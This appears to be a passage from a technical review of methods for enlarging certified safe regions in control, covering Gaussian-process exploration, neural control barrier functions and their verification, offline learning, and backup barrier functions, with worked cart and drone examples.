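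The prediction is linear in u apart from a constant, and each variance is quadratic in u. The square root is therefore the length of a vector whose entries are also linear in u apart from constants. A limit on such a length is a second-order cone constraint, which is convex, so a computer can still find the nearest safe control quickly if one exists.

The cart with unknown θ shows how the condition can fail. Take

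h = 1 − x − v² for v > 0,

and put the cart at x = −0.5 with v = 1. Then h = 0.5 and ḣ = −1 − 2θu. With γ = 1, the barrier condition requires ḣ ≥ −0.5. If the true θ is 1, full braking satisfies this easily, with ḣ = 1.

Suppose that before any measurement, the GP's interval for θ runs from −1.5 to 1.5 (a standard deviation of 0.75, with a multiplier of 2 for simplicity). The worst case for ḣ is then −1 − 3|u|, which is at most −1 (at u = 0), so no control passes. The cart has good brakes, but without measurements the program can't determine which sign of u applies them.

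### Exploring to recover a safe control

When this happens, Capone and colleagues apply the control with the highest upper bound on ḣ, adding the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. They then measure the result, update the GP and check the condition again.

For the cart, the upper bound is −1 + 3|u|, so full throttle and full braking look equally good. If the program picks full throttle and measures an acceleration of 1, θ narrows to 0.98 ± 0.20, and full braking then guarantees ḣ ≥ 0.57. Full throttle was the wrong control, but it was as informative as full braking because the model assumes that throttle and brakes are equally strong.

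To prove that exploration ends, Capone and colleagues assume that at every state some control achieves ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε, where ε > 0 is known. Whenever the condition fails, the lower bound on ḣ for the chosen control is below −α(h). The upper bound is at least −α(h) + ε, because the rule picks the control with the highest upper bound and some control achieves that value. The program therefore takes a measurement only where the two bounds differ by at least ε. This can happen only finitely many times before the GP's uncertainty becomes too small to allow such a gap.

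The measurements must also be frequent enough. Under full throttle from the state above, the cart's barrier function h is 0.5 − 3t − 1.5t² after time t. With a measurement interval of 0.01, the mistake reduces h by only about 0.03 before it can be corrected. With an interval of 0.16, the cart leaves the region before the next measurement.

Capone and colleagues calculate the interval from the worst possible motion. If h has slope at most G, the state moves at speed at most M, and the program needs ΔN measurements, they use

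Δt = h(x)/(G · M · ΔN).

If h = 1 and GM = 20 per second, the machine cannot reach the boundary in less than 0.05 seconds. Taking 1,000 measurements in that time requires one every 0.05 milliseconds.

Their 2023 proof has a gap in its count of measurements, because it applies a bound on a sum of variances to a sum of standard deviations. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, by the same researchers, closes the gap by squaring the terms first.

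### The bandit algorithm of 2025

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and favours those that might be best. Here the options are controls and the payoff is ḣ. The 2025 method still chooses the control with the highest upper bound on ḣ, but it adds a margin of ε/2 to the safety filter's condition. It therefore starts exploring when the best lower bound on ḣ falls to −α(h) + ε/2, while the machine is still some distance from the boundary. It holds each exploratory control for a time Δt before checking the filter again.

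The theorem requires a start well inside the region, with α(h) ≥ ε. The number of measurements N must satisfy

N > 32β²L_h²(Γ₁ + … + Γₙ)/(ε² ln(1 + 1/σₙₒᵢₛₑ²)),

and the interval must satisfy

Δt < ε/(2L_αL_hL_ẋN),

where L_α is the Lipschitz constant of α and L_ẋ bounds the speed of the state. (The paper prints the second inequality reversed and without the 2, but its proof needs this form.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine then stays in the region and stops exploring after at most N measurements.

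These requirements can be extreme. Suppose there are two state variables, B = L_h = L_α = 1, σₙₒᵢₛₑ = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, L_ẋ = 10, and each Γ stays at 10. The theorem then requires about 33,000 measurements, taken at 6.6 million per second. Halving ε quadruples the number of measurements and cuts the interval between them to an eighth.

The experiments used a slower rate of 100,000 measurements per second. In the first experiment, a simulated car had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 times its speed behind another car. The filter had no model of the car's dynamics, only ten initial data points for choosing the kernel's parameters. It often failed at first, but after about six seconds it no longer needed exploration, and h stayed positive for the full 100 seconds.

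In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor flew with an unknown ground effect, the change in thrust close to the ground. Its filter recovered after about two seconds, and the drone then hovered until the simulation ended at 50 seconds. The thrust limit was an acceleration of 15,000, about 1,500 times gravity. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a drone with ordinary motors could recover in time.

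The researchers also ran 100 simulations from different starting states and compared their rule with random exploratory controls. Their rule failed less often in both systems, but it still failed when measurements were too infrequent.

### Testing the brakes before they are needed

In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) collect data before the filter fails. They use a GP to learn only the model's error in predicting ḣ. The program continually checks that at least one known control direction can reliably raise h.

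For a machine with one input, let b be the predicted effect of one unit of control on ḣ, and s the standard deviation of that prediction. The check is

λ = β²s² − b² < 0,

which means that the predicted effect is larger than its uncertainty. With several inputs, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix. When λ rises to a small negative threshold, the program applies a control in the safe direction and measures the response. It also takes measurements at regular intervals.

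Castañeda and colleagues assume that λ is negative at the starting state, because of either a good model or a few measurements nearby. Their method therefore requires more initial knowledge than that of Capone and colleagues. For the cart before any measurement, b = 0 and βs = 3, so λ = 9 and the check fails.

In a test of the method, a similar simulated car started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a car travelling at 14, with a target speed of 24. With no earlier data, the controller braked briefly from time to time to learn how the brakes worked, and the car kept a safe distance. Without these brake tests, the same controller became unsafe even though it still took regular measurements, because most of them came from controls meant to reach the target speed. With informative earlier data, the car stayed safe without any brake tests.

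The revised version, *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), adds a simulation with an obstacle and a vehicle described by four state variables. The vehicle moved twice as fast as its model predicted and turned 1.5 times as fast. It entered the unsafe region under a filter based on the model but stayed out under the learning method.

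Castañeda and colleagues prove that the region is forward invariant with high probability, but the proof puts no limit on the size of the control input. A strong enough input makes the noise negligible, so one measurement can remove almost all uncertainty in the direction of that input. A car with limited brakes may need several measurements and may run out of room. The theorem also uses the older GP bound, whose constants are too large for practical use.

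Both groups assume that h is a valid control barrier function for the true system. Their methods can find a safe control that the engineer doesn't know, but they cannot make an invalid C₀ safe. The 2025 paper suggests starting with a smaller region that is easy to control and expanding it as data come in, but its experiments do not test this.

### The risk of exploring without a certificate

An obvious objection to Capone and colleagues' method is that the machine explores exactly when no control has a safety certificate. They acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the rule puts exploration ahead of safety at those moments.

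Their main answer is the theorem, which guarantees that a certified control becomes available before the machine reaches the boundary. They also argue that the chosen control is the safest one under an optimistic view of the uncertainty, so it should not damage the machine. This argument is weak when there is little data, as with the cart, where full throttle towards the wall looked as safe as full braking.

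The answer therefore depends on fast sampling, which is harder on a real machine than in these simulations. The theorem assumes that the noise in ẋ stays the same however short the sampling interval is. If the program computes accelerations from successive velocity readings, as in the earlier example, shortening the interval from 0.01 to 10⁻⁵ raises the typical error from 0.14 to about 141. A machine could avoid this by measuring acceleration directly, but it would still have to update the GP before each decision.

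Castañeda and colleagues reduce the risk by testing the brakes while the filter still has a safe control available. This worsens performance, because the car sometimes brakes when nothing is in its way. The 2025 paper also suggests exploring before the filter fails as a possible improvement to its method.

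## Neural certificates trained to cover more states

The methods for recovering a safe control assume that the barrier function h is given. To enlarge the region, an engineer needs a new h whenever the model improves. The searches described so far restrict h to ellipsoids, polynomials or piecewise-affine functions on triangles. Many researchers now use a neural network instead.

A network can represent a region with dents, corners or separate parts, and it doesn't need polynomial dynamics. It also scales better with the number of state variables. Going from ten state variables to twenty increases the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree four more than tenfold, while a network with two hidden layers of 64 units grows only from 4,929 parameters to 5,569.

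To train h, a computer samples states, calculates a loss that measures how badly h violates the barrier condition there, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. A loss of zero proves the condition only at the samples. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, trained a network on 100,000 states of a pendulum with two state variables and still found violations on a denser test set. With ten state variables, a grid of 100,000 samples has only about three values per axis. Until someone proves the condition between the samples, the set where h ≥ 0 is only a candidate for a certified region.

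A loss that penalises only violations does not account for the region's size. For the cart, h = c − x² − v² satisfies the barrier condition for every c from 0 to 1, so a disc of radius 0.01 has the same zero loss as the unit disc. The loss therefore needs an extra term that favours larger regions.

### Learning the certificate, the model and the controller together

Luo and Ma's algorithm CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL) runs the whole expansion cycle with neural networks. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Each round of CRABS has four steps:

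1. Run the machine with the current controller plus random noise, and record the motion.
2. Retrain a model of the dynamics on all the recordings.
3. Train a new h for the current controller and model.
4. Improve the controller's reward while keeping it certified by h.

In step 1, the program draws 100 noisy controls and looks for one whose predicted next states all lie in the region. If it finds none, it uses the controller without noise, which the previous round should have made safe.

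Besides meeting the stepwise invariance condition, the function h has to be positive at the starting state x₀ and negative at every disallowed state. Luo and Ma build the conditions on x₀ and the disallowed states into the formula:

h(x) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(ψ(x) − ψ(x₀))) − b(x).

Here ψ is a neural network, and b is a hand-written penalty that is close to 0 on allowed states and above 1 on disallowed ones. At x₀ the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69, so h(x₀) is about 0.31. At a disallowed state the logarithm is positive and b exceeds 1, so h is negative. Both results hold for any network parameters, so the network only has to be trained to satisfy the invariance condition.

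The penalty in the experiments does not quite fit this argument. For an angle limit θ_max, it is 0 within the limit and 100(|θ|/θ_max − 1) beyond it. Luo and Ma state that the penalty equals 1 at the limit, but by this formula it is 0 there and reaches 1 only when |θ| exceeds θ_max by 1%. A thin strip of disallowed states could therefore end up inside the region.

For invariance, the program looks for the worst predicted move out of the region and trains h to reduce

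max over x in C and over predicted next states x⁺ of −h(x⁺).

If this maximum is at most zero, no predicted move leaves the region. The maximum is hard to find because the violation can have many separate peaks. The program keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards larger violations in partly random steps. The randomness keeps the candidates spread out, whereas plain gradient ascent tends to bring many of them to the same peak. Since h changes little in one training step, each search starts from the previous candidates.

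Training can repair a violation by raising h at x⁺, which adds that state to the region, or by lowering h at x, which removes that one. Nothing so far stops it from removing states until few are left. Luo and Ma therefore add the term

λ · average of relu(ĥ(x) − h(x)), with λ = 0.001,

where ĥ is the previous round's certificate, and relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. If the term is zero over the whole state space, h is at least as large as ĥ everywhere, and the new region contains the old one. The term penalises losing states certified earlier but does not reward certifying new ones. New states have to come from repairs that raise h at x⁺, and more of these succeed as the model improves. The program also takes the average over the search candidates, not over evenly spread states, so the region may shrink in places where there are few candidates.

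To estimate uncertainty, CRABS trains five networks on the same data from different random starting points and treats their five predictions as the set of possible next states. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Their range is a rough substitute for a GP interval. If each network were equally likely to predict too high or too low, independently of the others, all five would err on the same side one time in 16, and the true value would lie outside their range. With four state variables, this would happen to at least one of them about 23% of the time. Networks trained on the same data may also share errors, which would make the coverage worse.

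Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks. Two use a pendulum, a system with two state variables. In *Upright* the controller keeps the pole vertical, and in *Tilt* it holds the pole at the largest angle the motor can sustain. The other two use a cart with a pole on top, a system with four state variables. In *Move* the cart has to travel far to one side without dropping the pole, and in *Swing* the pole has to swing widely without reaching its limit. All except *Upright* reward the controller for working close to the safety limit.

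CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. The four reinforcement learning methods in the comparison had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the pendulum, and according to Luo and Ma, CRABS reduced violations overall from several hundred to none. Two of those methods also received 40,000 recorded steps, some of them unsafe, which the count excludes. However, SAC, an algorithm without safety constraints, earned the highest reward on *Move* and *Swing*.

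The count of zero violations starts only after CRABS has a safe controller. To get one, Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, tested the controller every 10,000 steps and took the first one that was safe. Nothing prevented violations during that preliminary run, so on a real machine, the first controller would have to come from another source. The four runs without violations are also limited evidence, since they show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation in a run is at most 53%. Luo and Ma claim no formal guarantee because they have no worst-case bound for either the search or the five-network model.

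They also tried a version with a fixed, hand-made h. It earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the controller sometimes could not find a control to keep the system in the hand-made region, as happens when a region contains irrecoverable states.

Plots of the *Move* task show the region growing from round to round, but Luo and Ma do not report its volume. A run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor for three of the tasks and about 60 hours for *Swing*, including 33 hours for training h. Luo and Ma expect the dynamics model to be the main obstacle to handling more state variables, because it would need much more data to be accurate.

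### Rewarding volume directly

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, reached ten state variables by assuming that the dynamics are known. Their concern is a CBF that demands more than the motors can deliver. Let r(x) be a smooth function that is at least zero exactly on the allowed set. For a system in which the control affects r only through its second derivative, like the cart's position, they use

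h(x) = r(x) + c·ṙ(x) − (ψ(x) − ψ(x_e))²,

with a constant c > 0, and take the region where both r and h are at least zero. The term ṙ brings the control into ḣ. The square can only lower h, so the network can remove states from the region but can never add a disallowed one. It vanishes at x_e, a state the engineer knows to be safe, so x_e always stays in.

Liu and colleagues require ḣ ≥ 0 only on the region's boundary. Their program places 500 states there, moves them along the boundary towards the worst violations, and then adjusts h to reduce those violations. Checking each state takes little computation because ḣ is linear in u, so the best control is always at a corner of the permitted set. For a quadrotor with four limited motors, the program compares only 16 corners.

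To enlarge the region, the training loss includes the sum of sigmoid(−m(x)) over sampled states, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and m(x) is the smaller of r(x) and h(x). Each term is close to 1 for states far outside the region and close to 0 for states deep inside, so the sum is a smoothed count of the samples left out. The slope of each term has magnitude 0.25 at m = 0 but only 0.007 at m = 5, so training mostly brings in states near the boundary.

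On a toy cart-pole problem, the learned region had 95% of the largest possible volume. The main test used a simulated quadrotor balancing a pendulum, where neither the quadrotor nor the pendulum may tilt too far. Increasing the weight of the volume term from 0 to 200 raised the region's share of the state space from 0.0057% to 0.0191%. In ten dimensions, this 3.3-fold increase is equivalent to stretching the region by only 13% in every direction.

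Liu and colleagues compared their network with a hand-designed function whose parameters they also optimised, and with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short path that must end in a small region known to be safe.

| Method | Boundary states with a safe control | Simulated runs that stayed inside | Volume relative to the network's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
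| Hand-designed function | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.87 |
| MPC | – | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The entries in the last column are ratios, since Liu and colleagues describe the MPC region as 8.4% of the size of theirs. The hand-designed region is therefore about 54 times as large as the network's. They say that the hand-designed function does poorly on every measure, and they do not mention the size of its region. But at more than a fifth of that region's boundary states, no permitted control keeps the system inside, so the region is not valid. Volumes are worth comparing only between valid regions, because the allowed set itself is at least as large as the hand-designed region.

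The network's region also fails by that standard because 1% of its boundary states have no safe control. The MPC region was larger in one two-dimensional slice, and Liu and colleagues conclude that their algorithm could have found a larger valid region. The main text gives a training time of about 2 hours, but the appendix reports an average of 14 hours over five random starts.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the volume term. The sigmoid is never zero, so even the valid h with the largest region has a positive loss. Training can reduce this loss by enlarging the region until h violates the barrier condition, and the term's weight sets the trade-off between validity and size. The relu term in CRABS is safer in this respect because it drops to zero once h is at least as large as the old certificate.

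### Starting from a known region or a known controller

*Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) starts from a hand-made CBF that is valid but too cautious, and trains a network to predict how much to add to it. The method assumes an accurate model, so the program can collect unsafe examples without visiting unsafe states. At regular intervals, the program simulates the machine some way into the future under the current filter. If the simulation reaches a disallowed state, the program stores that state as an unsafe example, and an MPC controller takes over the real machine.

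Dai and colleagues first tested a cart with no input limits and a speed limit of 3 metres per second. The hand-made function h = 2 − v permits only 2 metres per second. The learned function recovered the limit of 3 along most of the track, but was less accurate near both ends, where the cart had never moved at close to full speed. In a second test, with a ball on a tilting beam, the hand-made function limited the beam's angle to 0.5 radians instead of the permitted 0.75. With the learned function, the simulated runs stayed within the true limits for several values of γ. They do not verify either learned function, and the first test leaves out input limits, which are the main reason CBFs fail.

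So and colleagues start from a controller instead of a region. They define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system will have if it starts at x and follows a fixed controller. Along such a trajectory h never decreases, because the future from a later state is part of the future from an earlier one. h is therefore a CBF, and its region consists of all states from which the controller keeps the system in allowed states forever.

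The cart shows how much depends on the controller. Under u = −x, the cart swings with an amplitude of √(x² + v²), so its smallest distance to a wall is

h = 1 − √(x² + v²).

The region is the unit disc. If the controller instead brakes fully and then stays at rest, the smallest distance occurs either now or at the stopping point, so h is the smaller of 1 − |x| and 1 − |x + v|v|/2|. The region is then the whole kernel.

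For a complicated machine, where nobody knows the best controller in advance, So and colleagues train a network to predict h for some initial controller, build a safety filter from it, and repeat the process with the filtered controller. If the network were exact, the certified safe region would never shrink from one iteration to the next. On the cart, two iterations gave a region that almost filled the kernel.

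In this method, simulations provide the values the network has to predict, so training needs no volume term or search for the worst state. On a pair of simulated quadrotors with twelve state variables in total, two iterations left about 90% fewer unsafe states than the next best method. On a model of an F-16 with 16 state variables, the safe region was clearly larger than those of the other methods, including the one by Liu and colleagues. The team also flew two real drones that had to avoid a walking robot while staying in communication range of each other. They stress that without verification they cannot claim the network is a valid CBF. The training also assumes an accurate model.

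### Proving that a trained network is valid

Branch-and-bound verification checks the states between samples without using one Lipschitz constant for the whole region. The program divides the state space into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the slack q in each. If the bound is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

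The tank's slack is q(x) = 1 − 1.8|x| + x². On an interval from a to b, with a ≥ 0, the slack is at least 1 − 1.8b + a². For the interval from 0 to 1, this bound is −0.8, which is negative and so proves nothing. Splitting the interval in half gives a bound of 0.1 on the left, which is enough, and −0.55 on the right, which needs further splitting. Seven intervals are enough to cover 0 to 1, and 14 cover the whole region, compared with 22 evenly spaced grid points.

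For a network, the program passes the range of inputs through each layer in turn to get a range for h, and calculates a range for the gradient of h similarly. The bounds are conservative because the program assumes that h, its gradient and the dynamics can all take their worst values at once, so a box that fails the check may still satisfy the condition.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues run this check repeatedly during training. The program splits failing boxes into smaller ones, down to a minimum size. If a box of that size still fails, the program adds its centre to the training data. For the pendulum, a network with 36 hidden units passed the check after about 20 minutes in total. A conventional grid method found a slightly larger region in less than two minutes, but without a proof, and a few test points violated its condition. For a navigation task with four state variables and a much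 larger network, they report training without collisions but no verification result. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses limits that vary linearly across each region instead of constants. In the tank example, x² is never below its tangent at the middle of an interval, so the tangent can serve as a lower limit. Two intervals are then enough for the right half of the region instead of seven. The paper applies linear limits to the network, its gradient and the dynamics, and divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

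They verified six networks, each for a different system, on an old graphics processor. For comparison, they ran dReal, a general solver for logical formulas about real numbers, on the four networks where it applied.

| Hidden layers | Time | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
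| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | – |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | – |

The largest network took less than two and a half minutes, while one of the smaller ones took 36 minutes because its system required three million regions. Network size is therefore no longer the only bottleneck. All six networks passed on 100% of the state space, but this figure includes states outside the candidate region, where the barrier condition doesn't apply, so it doesn't measure how large the certified regions are.

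In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) pass whole sets of states through the network, rather than sample states, and calculate the training loss from the worst value each set could produce. A loss of zero proves that h has the right sign on all starting and unsafe states and that the system moves strictly inwards everywhere on the boundary. The boundary moves whenever the network changes, so the program encloses it again in every training step by splitting the state space and discarding parts where h cannot be zero.

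Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. It applies to systems without a control input, so an engineer has to fix the controller first. The loss has no volume term because the aim is only to separate given starting states from given unsafe ones. An engineer who wants the region to grow could use the previous region as the set of starting states. A loss of zero would then guarantee that the new region contains the old one, whereas the relu term in CRABS only encourages this.

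Control engineers can also use general tools for such proofs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on one of them. But these proofs assume known dynamics. The method of Vertovec and colleagues can handle dynamics given by a neural network, but the proof then covers the network and not the machine it models. The robust barrier condition would extend the proof to the machine if the intervals for d are valid. Its penalty k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) requires only upper bounds on the slope of h and on σ in each region, and the verifier already calculates the bounds on the slope.

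### Learning from recordings alone

Some methods avoid exploration altogether and learn h from a fixed set of recordings. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, do this without a model of the dynamics during the training of h. Their starting point is the equation

h(x) = min(r(x), max over u of h(x⁺)),

where r is again the safety margin and x⁺ the next state. A state is only as safe as its own margin and the best state the controller can reach next. A sufficiently low constant also solves this equation, so they mix in a small share of r(x) to rule that out.

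The recordings show only a few controls at each state, and a network's estimates for the others would be unreliable. Tayal and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. For example, if two recorded next states from similar positions have h = 0.2 and h = 0.8, their ordinary average is 0.5, while their expectile with a weight of 0.9 on the high side is 0.74. The higher value is reasonable if the difference comes from the controls, because the controller can choose the better one, but it is too optimistic if the difference comes from a gust of wind.

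The safety filter still requires a model of the dynamics, so they train one separately. In a simulated vehicle task with three state variables, they compare their method with earlier ones over 500 episodes and five random starts. The table includes plain imitation of the recorded controls and four of the other methods.

| Method | Safe episodes | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.9% | 42.5% |
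| NCBF (barrier from expert trajectories) | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| iDBF (barrier that avoids unfamiliar states) | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| CCBF (barrier with an uncertainty penalty) | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| FISOR (no safety filter) | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 92.6% |

With the true dynamics in the filter, the share of safe episodes rose to 99.5%. When the team used the learned dynamics to train h as well, the share fell to 94.6%, probably because the model had to predict the effects of controls that the recordings did not contain. The method also had the fewest violations on five simulated walking and swimming robots, which had to stay under a speed limit.

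About one in 58 vehicle episodes still ended in a violation, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. The recordings contained unsafe behaviour, which the imitating controller reproduced. A machine that expands its region safely will not collect such examples, so it has to infer the boundary of the unsafe region from safe data alone.

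## Enlarging the region with stored safe trajectories

Most methods so far search for one function h with a large region, which is a non-convex problem. An engineer can avoid this search by starting from a small safe region and adding states from which a controller leads back to it. Each addition then requires a check instead of an optimisation.

### Backup control barrier functions

A backup CBF starts from a small invariant set, the base set, and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a drone, the base set might be the states close to a steady hover, and the backup controller might be an autopilot that flies back to the hover point. The certified region contains every state from which the backup controller reaches the base set within a time horizon T without leaving the allowed set. This region is invariant under the backup controller, because the controller can also reach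 the base set within T from every later state along the way.

The region usually has no formula. At each state, the program simulates the backup controller for a time T and computes

h(x) = the smaller of min r(path) and h₀(end of path),

where r is at least zero exactly on the allowed set, and h₀ is the barrier function of the base set. So and colleagues train a network to predict a similar margin, while a backup CBF recomputes it at every control step. The safety filter imposes the barrier condition at each moment of the simulated path. Chen and colleagues prove that the backup controller always satisfies these conditions, so the filter has a solution even when the inputs are limited.

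For the cart, suppose the base set contains all states at rest between the walls and the backup controller brakes fully. A cart at speed v takes time v to stop, so a horizon T covers speeds up to T. For T up to 2, the region's area grows with the horizon as 4T − T³/3.

| Horizon T | Area of the region | Share of the viability kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 37% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 69% |
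| 1.5 | 4.88 | 91% |
| 2 | 5.33 | 100% |

A longer horizon never shrinks the region, because a path that has reached the base set stays there. But a longer horizon cannot compensate for a weak backup controller. If the controller brakes at only half strength, the region stops growing at an area of 3.77, or 71% of the kernel.

Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on the controller in a simulated lane-keeping task with three state variables. Their first backup controller gave a larger region than a sum-of-squares program, but a smaller one than a grid method, whose region was nearly maximal. With a more aggressive controller that also brought the car to a stop, the region was almost identical to the grid method's.

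The drawback is that the backup CBF needs more computation while the machine runs. The grid method took 37.3 seconds in advance and then 0.5 milliseconds per control step. The backup CBF needed no advance computation but took about 5 milliseconds per step. On a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, too many for either of the other methods, the backup CBF took about 33 milliseconds per step, which allows 30 steps per second.

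A longer horizon adds to this computation, because the program has to simulate a longer path and impose the barrier condition at more moments. In practice it checks the condition only at sampled moments, and Ong and colleagues note that this relaxes the definition of the region. The backup path could leave the allowed set between two samples, so a rigorous filter needs an extra margin.

The filter can also be conservative inside a large region, because it evaluates the safety of the backup path and not of what the machine is about to do. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the backup CBF with gatekeeper, a filter that looks for the longest time the proposed controller can continue before a safe switch to the backup controller. In five simulated trials, a robot had to pass through a corridor used by a moving obstacle. The backup CBF left the proposed control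 unchanged in 28.8% of steps, compared with 87.5% for gatekeeper. The robot never reached its goal with the backup CBF, but did with gatekeeper.

### Passing from ball to ball

Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, keep the horizon short and enlarge the target instead. This works because horizons add up. If the target is the region for a horizon of 5 seconds, another 5 seconds of prediction gives the region for 10 seconds. The program cannot store the first region exactly because it has no formula, so it stores balls inside it, placed along simulated backup paths. (Distances are measured in scaled coordinates, so the balls are ellipsoids in the original ones.)

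A chain of balls has to meet these conditions:

- Every ball lies in the allowed set.
- After a fixed time ϑ under the backup controller, every state in a ball is in the next ball.
- No trajectory can slip out of the chain on the way from one ball to the next.
- The last ball lies inside the base set or inside a ball from an earlier chain.
- The chain lasts no longer than the horizon T.

The third condition is necessary because arriving in the next ball is not enough. If the balls have radius 0.1 and their centres are 0.5 apart, a trajectory between them crosses a gap that no ball covers. Uzun and Daş rule this out by requiring

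R′² ≥ (1 + 2μϑ)R² + ‖d‖² + 2RE.

Here R and R′ are the radii of a ball and its successor, and d is the vector between their centres. The number μ bounds how fast nearby trajectories separate, and is negative if they converge. E measures how much d differs from a straight step at the first centre's velocity.

In the simplest case, all trajectories run in parallel at the same constant speed, so μ and E are zero and the condition becomes R′² ≥ R² + ‖d‖². This means the next ball must cover the front half of the current one. A trajectory can leave a ball only through its front half, so any trajectory leaving the current ball is already inside the next one.

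The balls must grow along the path in this case. Shorter steps reduce the growth and give a better fit, but they use more memory. Over a distance D in N equal steps, the squared radius must increase by D²/N. With a first radius of 0.1 and D = 0.5, the last ball must have a radius of 0.187 with 10 steps, 0.122 with 50 and 0.102 with 500.

### Why the union is invariant and can only grow

The invariance proof gives each ball with centre c the function

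β(x) = (R² − ‖x − c‖²)/R,

which is at least zero exactly inside the ball. The maximum of these functions and the base set's barrier function describes the whole union. Suppose that a trajectory is about to leave the union. It must then be on the surface of some ball and not in the interior of any other. The condition on the radii ensures that β is not decreasing there under the backup controller, so the trajectory cannot leave. It passes from ball to ball until it reaches the base set, which takes at most T for each chain it follows.

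Adding a new chain leaves all earlier balls unchanged, so the union can only grow. Every prediction that ended in the old union also ends in the new one, so the certified region never loses a state, but it can when an engineer replaces h after a new search.

Uzun and Daş also prove that a suitable chain exists along any finite backup path that stays strictly inside the allowed set and ends inside the base set or a stored ball. Adding the chain strictly enlarges the union if the path starts outside it.

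But the balls in that proof can be very small. If nearby trajectories separate at a rate μ = 1 for 5 time units, the first ball is about 150 times smaller than with μ = 0. If the path's speed and acceleration stay the same, the proof requires about 22,000 times as many steps. The method therefore works best with a backup controller that makes trajectories converge.

### A quadrotor in a narrow slot

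Uzun and Daş tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had six state variables and moved in a vertical plane. The quadrotor started at a height of 11 metres and had to descend to height 0 inside a slot 1 metre wide. The backup controller returned it to a hover at 12 metres. With the stored balls, the prediction horizon was always 5 seconds.

Every 5 seconds, the program simulated where the main controller would take the drone next and tested the backup path from there. If the prediction ended outside the union, the program followed the path further until it reached the base set or a stored ball, then placed a chain along the path. It added each set of accepted chains 5 seconds after the search began.

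| Filter | Horizon | Lowest height where the drone could hover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backup CBF | 5 s | 8.64 m |
| Standard backup CBF | 7.5 s | 5.04 m |
| Standard backup CBF | 10 s | Reached the goal at 0 m |
| Stored balls, after the first addition | 5 s | 5.33 m |
| Stored balls, after the second addition | 5 s | 2.36 m |
| Stored balls, after the third addition | 5 s | −0.49 m |

The effect of the horizon follows from the backup controller's gains. If the drone starts from rest, the controller reduces its height error to 41% of the initial value in 5 seconds, 20% in 7.5 seconds and 9% in 10 seconds. A drone at 8.64 metres starts 3.36 metres below the hover point and is about 1.4 metres below it after 5 seconds. A drone at 5.04 metres takes 7.5 seconds to get that close.

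Simulating the backup path took a median of 1.2 milliseconds per step with the 5-second horizon and 2.5 milliseconds with the 10-second horizon. The rest of the filter's work rose from 0.6 to at most 1.1 milliseconds as the number of balls reached 6,229. These figures exclude the search for new balls. The stored balls therefore saved some time per step, but the standard filter with a 10-second horizon would also have been fast enough, since the drone had 20 milliseconds for each step. A stronger test would use a machine for which the longer simulation is too slow.

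The 6,229 balls need only about 350 kilobytes of memory, because each is stored as six coordinates and a radius. But Uzun and Daş have no bound on how many balls a task will need, and they list finding one as future work. They also assume without proof that the base set in the simulation meets their definition.

### Growth without learning the dynamics

Every ball depends on a simulated path, and Uzun and Daş assume that the simulation uses the true dynamics. The region grows only through computation and memory, without any new information about the drone's motors or the air. It can grow at most to the set of states from which the backup controller can safely reach the base set.

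A wrong model would make the additions unsafe. Suppose the cart's program predicts paths using full braking strength, but the real brakes have only half that strength. With a long enough horizon, the program certifies the full area of 5.33, although only 3.77 of it is recoverable. Storing more paths from the same model would not reveal the mistake.

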